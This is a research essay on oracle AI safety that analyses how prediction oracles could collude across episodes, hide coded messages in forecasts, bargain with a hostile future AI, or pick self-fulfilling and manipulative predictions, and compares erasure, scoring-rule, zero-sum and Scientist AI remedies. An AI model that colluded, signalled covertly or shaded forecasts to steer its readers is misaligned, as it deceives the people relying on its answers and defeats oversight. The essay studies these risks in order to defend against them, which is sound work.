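A low-bandwidth oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, so even CDT oracles can collude. Suppose oracle 2 sees oracle 1's answer before giving its own, and a particular pair of answers leads to a hostile AI that rewards both oracles. Once oracle 1 has given its answer from the pair, oracle 2 gives the other because doing so causes the reward. Oracle 1 foresees this, so it gives the first answer. Neither needs to believe that their choices are linked by anything other than cause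 and effect.

Longer chains are possible if the AI arrives within every oracle's episode. Their length depends on how much reward an oracle risks by joining. Suppose each oracle picks from 32 answers, which carries 5 bits, and each has a 1% chance of failing to add its part. If a failed attempt earns 0 and an honest answer earns 0.8, the first oracle will start only if the chance that all the others succeed is above 80%. That allows 22 successors, and 23 oracles can send 115 bits, or about 14 characters of plain text. If a dangerous answer earns as much as the honest one, an oracle loses nothing by joining and this limit disappears.

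Counterfactual oracles don't collude in this way, because the AI appears only in episodes where people read the answers, and the oracles earn no reward in those episodes. They cooperate only by exchange, with each giving something in a world where it earns no reward. Armstrong judges that low-bandwidth oracles that answer at the same moment, without seeing one another's answers, are again safe under CDT and AFDT but dangerous under FDT.

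### An oracle that may be a simulation

Even a CDT oracle can behave like an FDT one if it doesn't know which copy it is. Suppose oracle 2 predicts oracle 1 by simulating it, and oracle 1 thinks it might be the simulation. If it is, its answer causes oracle 2's choice. That possibility gives oracle 1 a causal reason to give the manipulative message, provided it cares about the real oracle's reward. The same problem applies to AFDT and to oracles in separate episodes.

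Armstrong's remedy is to tell the oracle in advance that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that it should behave as though this were true even if it isn't. The commenter Ofer asked how anyone could do this for a model trained by supervised learning. A distant superintelligence simulating the oracle could have generated all its training data and its present input, including the statement about the box, so nothing in those data would identify the box its designers mean.

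Armstrong replied that one could describe two worlds to the oracle: a galaxy of stars and particles that obey the laws of physics, and a simulation inside another AI that produces the same observations. The oracle would then have to give the simulation zero probability. He conceded that this fails against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but thought it would work against most.

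Ofer objected that this assumes designers can set the oracle's starting beliefs before they build it. If they instead scale up an ordinary training process, they can only put the instruction into the question, and simulated questions can contain it too. In those simulations, the answer with the lowest loss could be whatever the superintelligence wants. The objection seems right about trained models, but it matters only if a model reasons about where it is and answers accordingly, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

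### Assuming that one's own algorithm returns nothing

Another reader argued that oracles could produce a dangerous message without bargaining. One oracle predicts share prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. In the first oracle's simulation, the crop forecasts contain the code of a hostile AI. People run the code, and the AI manipulates share prices so that they spell out the same code. The first oracle correctly predicts those prices. The second reasons in the same way about crops, so each forecast makes the other accurate. Myopia and causal reasoning don't rule this out, because neither oracle chooses its answer for its effects.

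The reader proposed that each oracle assume its own algorithm returns nothing wherever anyone runs it. Inside its simulation, the oracle would search for every process with the same logical structure as itself, including other systems that try to predict it, and delete their outputs. The other oracle would then be alone in the simulated world and as safe as a single counterfactual oracle. The reader argued by induction that any number of oracles would be safe.

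To delete an output, the oracle must suppose that a fixed program returns something it doesn't. The reader compared this to simulating a world in which every calculation of the millionth digit of pi comes out as 7. Mathematics books in that world would print a 7, and their counts of sevens would be off by one from that digit on. This seems intelligible, but the reader admitted it might be hard to define what counts as a calculation. A narrow definition would miss a rival's oracle with a different design, while a broad one might delete the work of human analysts.

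Somebody else objected that one oracle can return nothing without the other knowing it. Deleting outputs inside the simulation answers the objection if the other oracle runs or imitates the first one's program. If the other oracle relies on records of the first one's past outputs, the deletion doesn't change its expectations. AFDT faces the same difficulty, and Armstrong saw a similarity between the two proposals. AFDT uses its assumption only to predict others before it chooses an answer.

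### How language models reason about their copies

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, and several colleagues built DTBench to test how language models reason about situations in which an agent's choice carries information about similar agents. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of DTBench's 537 questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. Designers therefore can't count on a capable oracle failing to understand a bargain like Armstrong's.

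Models also tend to endorse the theories that allow such bargains. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers when asked for the correct decision theory. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems and found that the models supported EDT about 84% of the time. The two results needn't conflict, because EDT and FDT recommend the same choice in many of these problems.

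It is harder to tell how deep the preference goes. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven leading models of early 2026 on Newcomb's problem, and all took one box. When the author cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. The essay suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box now yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so a consistent EDT agent would also switch. Taking one box remains better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. The author calls the test an exploration and warns that the wording may have affected the answers.

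*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have a similar structure. The oracles' situation is closer to the twin case. The essay also notes that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons.

All these tests ask a model for advice or a choice, so they don't measure whether a model trained to forecast uses any decision theory when it settles on a number. A consequence-blind predictor that had learned decision theory as a subject could score 98% on DTBench and still report its honest estimate of a share price. A closer test would ask a model for forecasts and, in only some cases, tell it that a copy of it is forecasting a related quantity and that both would score better if both shaded their answers. If its forecasts differed in those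 cases, the link between copies would be affecting its predictions.

Training can change these attitudes. In the Kimi experiment, the team trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, played against a copy of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and its partner lost 1. The team sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score exceeded the group's average.

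If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while a defector averages about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though a group of cooperators would earn more than a group of defectors. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The team stresses that it built the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, that the pressure in ordinary training may be much weaker, and that later training might easily override it.

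A shift towards CDT may not keep oracles honest, because this way of scoring answers favours whatever does best against the rest of the group. In the two-oracle game, honesty does best only while fewer than about 81% of the group manipulate. If a code can be hidden with almost no penalty, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

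## The case for removing the incentive by other means

Hiding answers, separating episodes and sharing random draws each remove one way an oracle could gain from influencing people. Rubi and Johannes argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind, meaning that it chooses predictions without regard to their effects. Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive more directly, by changing how they score forecasts or by keeping live forecasts out of training. Most of their methods let people read every answer.

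### An oracle can know that a question is hypothetical

Rubi and Johannes use an example to show why predicting an imaginary world doesn't stop an oracle from influencing the real one. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight knows that neither exists, but may still pick whichever hero will impress their friends. Similarly, a counterfactual oracle can know that people read 99 of every 100 answers, and can describe the unread hundredth case in words chosen to influence the readers of the other 99.

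Armstrong and O'Rorke's reward doesn't encourage this, since it is always zero in a read episode, but it doesn't always discourage it either. When Alice asks for a company's profit, one number scores best, but when she asks for an essay, many essays may score equally well, and the formula doesn't determine which of them the oracle writes. An oracle with any aim beyond the reward could use that freedom without losing reward. Shifting a number slightly also loses little reward. For the company that normally makes 6, a forecast of 6.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error in erased episodes, or 0.0001 per question on average at an erasure rate of 1%.

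According to Rubi and Johannes, having an oracle describe an imaginary world doesn't make it safer if it does so to influence the real one. An oracle that ignores the real world but tries to influence the imaginary one is better, but still dangerous. They consider an oracle safe only if it can't influence the imaginary world and is unaware of the real one.

A consequence-blind oracle that predicts the real world can still arrive at a self-confirming forecast, as Maxwell's predictor did, by modelling the system people consult without recognising that system as itself. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying but possibly safer than the usual case, because the oracle wouldn't have chosen that forecast to serve an objective.

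Designers can build the assumption that nobody reads the oracle's answer into either its objective or its beliefs. An oracle with a counterfactual objective knows that it exists and that people will probably read its answer, but its task is to predict what would happen if nobody did. Erasure trains this kind of oracle. An oracle with counterfactual beliefs tries to predict the real world but wrongly believes that nobody will see its prediction.

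The false belief that nobody will read its answers offers more safety, because it leaves the oracle no reason to choose its words to influence readers. But the belief is hard to create, as the difficulty of removing a model's knowledge of itself shows, and probably hard to maintain. If Alice asks why a share price jumped yesterday, and the cause was the oracle's own forecast, the oracle would have to settle on a false explanation or work out that people read its forecasts. One reader of the essay called designs that impair an AI's thinking "just begging to be broken" and preferred strange goals to strange beliefs. The counterfactual objective is easier to train, but it leaves the oracle with all the knowledge it needs to influence people, so safety depends on whether training also gave it a reason to do so.

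### Scoring only the direct effect of an answer

One commenter on Armstrong's design thought that the zero rewards and shutdowns were over-engineered. An answer can affect its score by matching the outcome or by changing the outcome through its readers. The commenter proposed rewarding only the first effect, which doesn't pass through the outcome and which statisticians call the natural direct effect.

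Write F(o) for the outcome after people read the answer o, and F(∅) for the outcome after they read a blank. An ordinary oracle earns S(F(o), o). Apart from a constant, the direct effect of the answer is

S(F(∅), o)

The oracle is therefore scored on how closely its answer matches what would have happened if people had got a blank, even though they got an answer. For the company that normally makes 6, the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 has no systematic error under ordinary scoring. Under direct-effect scoring, it is off by 4.5, which adds 20.25 to the squared error. The best answer is 6, as with erasure, but Alice can read it every time.

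F(∅) never happens when people read an answer, so someone has to estimate it. The commenter would do this with a data set of random predictions, random decisions about whether anyone reads them, and the results. Random predictions would almost never contain a dangerous message. With a quadratic score, though, engineers already know how accuracy depends on the forecast and the outcome. They only need to learn what happens when people get no answer, which erased episodes record. Direct-effect scoring therefore still needs erased episodes, but in an earlier phase of data collection.

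After that phase, errors are hard to notice. If the engineers' model wrongly estimates the company's profit without a forecast at 7, the oracle will answer 7. Publishing that answer leads to a profit of 8.4, but only someone who already knows how strongly investors react can tell from this that the estimate was wrong. The model also becomes outdated as investors change their habits, and the simplest way to update it is to collect new blank answers.

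### Why a better scoring rule isn't enough

A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only optimal policy when forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines these rules when forecasts are performative, meaning they influence what they predict. It defines an honest forecast as one that matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public, so the honest forecasts are the self-confirming ones.

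In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a published probability p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are honest: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, none of them earns the most.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
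|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

An AI that maximises its expected score announces that a bank run is certain. The forecast is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers the expected score by only 0.003, but the announcement makes a run nearly certain, which reduces the variance from 0.09 to 0.051. A scoring rule designed to reward honesty therefore rewards a false report that helps to bring down a bank.

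Using such an AI only where a single honest forecast exists would still leave it an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the chance of a run were instead 36% plus 0.4 times the published probability, so that 60% is the only honest forecast. That forecast scores −0.24. A forecast of 80% leads to a run 68% of the time and scores −0.232, which is higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one, forecasts can influence outcomes in a way that makes a dishonest report the best one, even if exactly one honest forecast exists. If the pattern of influence is random, then under fairly mild conditions the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the best report was an average distance of 0.10 from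 the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the self-confirming forecast. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger and when the self-confirming forecast was in certain positions.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule with exponentially growing stakes can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty if the strength of the influence has a known limit. But accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With the influence in the last example, keeping the error within one percentage point makes accuracy near two-thirds about 28 times as important as accuracy near one-half, so a model trained this way might forecast badly near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation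 of yes-or-no events, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

Another approach is to stop paying for predictability. The expected quadratic score falls with both the variance of the outcome and the squared error of the forecast, and only the second part concerns honesty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose estimating the second part alone. If the same forecast o goes out in n similar cases and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, the penalty is

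(p̂ − o)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for the random scatter in p̂, so the average penalty equals the squared error. The false announcement that a run is certain then receives a penalty of 0.003, while all three honest forecasts receive none. But the method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a single bank provides only one. It also leaves an oracle indifferent between forecasts of 10% and 90%, so any unintended preference could determine whether the bank survives.

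Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing how the forecaster improves its forecasts. A learner can treat the latest outcome as fixed, move its forecast towards it, publish the new forecast and repeat. It never compares one future with another, yet under suitable conditions it ends at an honest forecast. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a learner that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. This is much safer than an AI that tries to cause a run, but the bank's fate then depends on an arbitrary starting point, whereas an erased forecast would describe what happens if the newspaper prints nothing.

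### Forecasting each action and choosing at random

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) starts with the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. (Rubi Hudson is the Rubi of Rubi and Johannes.) Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without this care and 20% of the time with it. Neither number is accurate as a forecast, because predicting 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while predicting 20% leaves the risk at 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. The patients then don't receive that care, and 90% of them die.

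The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and then choose. Both can be correct at once. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts avoid the problem if the conditions cover every route by which the forecast influences the outcome, which is hard to achieve. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants. The predictor can still influence what they order, for example by forecasting a bad meal so that they choose something cheap.

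Conditional forecasts create a new incentive, because the predictor can influence which action people take. If it honestly reports a 20% chance of death with extra care and 90% without, the unit gives the care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. If it instead claims a 95% chance of death even with extra care, the unit withholds the care, and the expected score is −0.09. The lie scores better because death without the care is easier to predict than survival with it, and nobody finds out what the care would have done. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if people always take the action that looks best, unless the rule depends on those people's preferences.

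One such rule, from a 2020 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, rewards the predictor in proportion to how good the result is for the user. It works if the designers can write down what the user values, which is the difficulty oracles were supposed to avoid.

A decision market with random choices takes another route. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker give every action some chance of being taken, and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action that the draw selects. If P(a) is the probability of action a, and S(a) the expected score of the forecast for it, the average reward is

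Σ P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = Σ S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them and does best by forecasting every action honestly. Suppose the unit follows the better-looking forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. Honesty averages −0.16 − 0.09 = −0.25, and the lie about extra care averages −0.7225 − 0.09 ≈ −0.81. Without dividing each score by the probability of the action taken, honesty would average about −0.159 and the lie about −0.096, so a 1% chance of exposure wouldn't be enough to deter the lie.

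That 1% serves much the same purpose as the erasure rate. Both probabilities create rare episodes that test something people would otherwise never observe, and lowering either one means fewer useful labels. At an erasure rate of 1%, the unit has to treat ten patients in every thousand without a forecast, though doctors can still use their own judgement. In the decision market, by contrast, the unit reads every forecast but deliberately withholds extra care from ten patients in every thousand, so nine of those ten die instead of two.

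Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Long lists of actions make the loss larger. With 50 alternatives at 1% each, the decision maker would pass up the apparent best action half the time. Dividing by the probability also makes the scores noisy, since a forecast for an action with a 1% chance has its score multiplied by 100 whenever that action is taken.

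Another weakness of decision markets, which matters more for oracles than for human experts, is that people read the forecasts that later earn the reward. A written forecast could persuade the doctors to ignore the draw or do something that isn't on the list.

### Predictors in a zero-sum game

Hudson's own solution uses at least two predictors and rewards each only for beating the others. With two predictors that forecast p₁ and p₂ for the action people take, the rewards are

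R₁ = S(F, p₁) − S(F, p₂)

R₂ = S(F, p₂) − S(F, p₁)

When there are more than two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the intensive care unit takes the more predictable action, every predictor's score rises by the same amount and their rewards don't change. A predictor can increase its reward only by being more accurate than its rivals.

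The decision maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In the main version, they believe the most favourable forecast for each action and take the action that then looks best. If one predictor claims that 95% would die with extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the unit believes the 20% forecast and gives the care. The honest predictor wins by 0.75² = 0.5625 on average. If one predictor instead claims that only 5% would die without extra care, the unit wrongly withholds it, but the liar loses to an honest rival by 0.85² = 0.7225.

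By the main theorem, honest reporting by every predictor is an equilibrium, so no predictor gains by lying if the others are honest. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Each predictor has a strict incentive to be honest about the action taken and no incentive to lie about the rest. By a companion theorem, among scoring rules that don't depend on what the decision maker wants, only zero-sum rules of this form have these properties. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

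The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, that the lists of actions and outcomes are finite, and that the decision maker has consistent preferences and sticks to the rule. Sticking to it might be hard when two forecasts disagree and the rule requires ignoring the gloomier one. For two predictors, Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works if the preferences meet a standard condition. The decision maker can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,024 actions take ten comparisons. If accurate forecasts for untaken actions also matter, the decision maker can choose at random among only the acceptable actions, without ever having to risk a disastrous one.

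Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Training deliberately adjusted the models based on how their forecasts influenced the user's choice, so that manipulation would be rewarded.

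Models trained without a remedy became more accurate about the action the user chose, because they pushed the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off early. Hudson tried two zero-sum versions. One set a model against an identical copy, and the other randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from it. In both, accuracy over all eight actions kept improving and the user ended up better off, and the differences were statistically significant.

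In another experiment, Hudson tried to train manipulation out of models that had already learned it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, which is like training on historical data. The version with two differing forecasts removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster. Its advantage was statistically significant over historical training but not over the identical-copy version. Hudson suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster a reason to have the disputed action chosen.

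The experiments support the theorem in an environment that meets most of its assumptions. They provide weaker evidence about two large models that have different information and write long answers. Hudson lists different information and more complex environments as future work.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher, and several colleagues want to train AI without rewarding it for live predictions. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and means of acting. The paper proposes a Scientist AI that has intelligence but no goals and few means of acting. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described how to train the Scientist AI's central predictor, which they call disinterested because it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

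The Scientist AI proposal starts by changing the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text and may pick up human drives in the process. In the Scientist AI's data, every record is either a direct observation or a claim by a named source. A sentence from a pamphlet, for example, is recorded as the fact that the pamphlet made this claim in a certain year. The predictor then has to explain why people say such things, and is less likely to adopt their goals.

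Training moves the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed data set and a broad set of starting beliefs. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. A company therefore couldn't choose between saved versions by keeping the one that had been most accurate in live use. The effects of published predictions may enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

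The predictor can still forecast its own influence. It treats publication as an intervention, something people do to the world, and answers questions such as "What will the profit be if we publish 6?" For the company in Armstrong's experiment, the correct answer is 7.8. No training signal passes from the forecast profit to the choice of what to publish.

A separate program, called the scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a number that stays correct after publication, here 10.5. If several numbers qualify, it picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, it could publish 10% because a run would be harmful. It also uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too far above the risk of giving no answer.

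Somebody still chooses predictions for their effects, but the choice happens in code that people can inspect. Erasure was meant to avoid that choice, and the scaffold brings back the question of who decides which future is better. However, the model includes silence among the possible outputs, so Alice could ask what the profit would be if the system published nothing. She would get 6, as with erasure, without hiding any real answer. The quality of that estimate would depend on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the data, which is again a form of exploration.

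Their safety argument ends in a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

At each level of training error, some share of untrained predictors would be dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and they expect C to be modest because training does not favour those errors. They have measured neither number, and if a model had somehow learned to plan, coordinated errors could be far more common than chance would suggest.

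The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or agents that other people build on top of the predictor. The design doesn't start from an existing language model, so tests on today's models could give only indirect evidence. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger system. If an agent proposes a software patch, for instance, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with safety limits before it allows the change. Both would also be subject to independent verification and operational controls.

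### Training on questions that have already resolved

A simpler way to keep live predictions out of training is to train on questions whose outcomes are already on record. Engineers could give a language model only information from before 1 March, ask for a share price on 1 June, and compare the forecast with the historical price. The forecast cannot affect that price, because the price was set before the forecast was made. Every question has a label available immediately, and people can read every live answer because none is used for training.

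Training on historical data gives the same protection as erasure during training, because influence earns no reward. The two methods differ once people start to use the model. Historical data can't show whether a model has learned to forecast 6 or 10.5 for a company that reacts to forecasts, but live erasure can. Hudson lists the move from past data to a world the model can influence as one of four ways manipulative prediction could arise even if nobody rewards it on purpose. The others are a model that searches for high-scoring answers, selection between models, and training methods that don't use gradients. Hudson also tested training the models on historical data first and then rewarding influence. The main results barely changed, so the earlier harmless training evidently didn't make those models immune to a later incentive.

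Resolved questions also don't provide the guarantee that Christiano wanted from a random draw, because a model can often distinguish a question about 2019 from one about next month.

Keeping the model up to date is harder still. Once people read its forecasts, their reactions can influence the outcomes of newly resolved questions. Repeatedly retraining the model on these outcomes would make its forecasts climb from 6 towards 10.5, as they did with two oracles that read each other's answers. Boeken and colleagues show that this drift doesn't occur if the model forecasts the profit conditional on everything through which its forecasts affect it, such as how much investors buy. The first correct forecast then stays correct after retraining.

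Engineers could also restrict new training data to questions that nobody asked the model at the time. They would not have to withhold any answers, but those questions may differ from the ones people do ask. To get a representative sample of unread answers, they would need erasure, which means picking some live questions at random and hiding the answers.

### How the methods compare with erasure

| Method | Answers forgone | Reliance on separate episodes | What a later AI could pay for |
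|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | One in 100 at a rate of 1% | Heavy | A message that nobody read |
| Direct-effect scoring | None in use, some during data collection | Moderate, since episodes can end at once | Nothing, if the score comes from a model of a blank answer |
| Decision market | None, but some bad actions | Heavy | A message that people read |
| Joint scoring | None | Moderate | A message that people read |
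| Scientist AI | None | Light, since live answers earn nothing | Nothing, through training |
| Resolved questions | None | Light, since outcomes come before answers | Nothing, through training |

Erasure is the only method on the list that routinely withholds answers, but withholding them provides new labels from the world in which people use the oracle. Direct-effect scoring and the Scientist AI have to get comparable evidence elsewhere, and resolved questions provide it only for the past.

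Joint scoring depends less on separate episodes than a decision market does. An easier question tomorrow helps both predictors equally, so neither has a reason to give a worse answer today to bring it about. But an earlier disagreement can still give them a reason to manipulate events. If one predictor forecast on Monday that a share price would be 10 on Friday and its rival forecast 6, each can gain by using Wednesday's answer to push the price toward its own forecast, though they would be pushing in opposite directions.

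The possibility that a later AI will reward the oracle for its help reverses the usual ranking, making erasure safer than a decision market or a zero-sum game. With erasure, people never read the message in an episode that earns a reward, so the later AI would have to reward help it didn't receive in its own world. In a decision market or a zero-sum game, people read the same answers that earn the rewards. An oracle could therefore describe an AI whose goals include rewarding it, and receive that reward within the same episode.

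Zero-sum scoring cancels part of that reward, because an AI that makes an event certain makes it easier for both predictors to forecast. But the AI can still favour one of them. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and one predictor reports 60.5% as a signal while its rival reports 60%. Without interference, the signal lowers the first predictor's expected score by 0.000025. If a later AI forces the event to happen, that predictor outscores its rival by about 0.004, so signalling raises its expected score when the chance of this is above about 0.6%. A written forecast has much more room than a single probability to include the design of an AI.

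If a model is trained on a fixed record, a later AI has no reward to offer it, unless the model has acquired a goal of its own that the AI could help achieve. Such training doesn't stop an accurate predictor from reproducing a text that a hostile AI would write, because the predictor needs no reward to do so. The Scientist AI's scaffold might withhold such a text, provided the predictor correctly predicts the harm the text would do.
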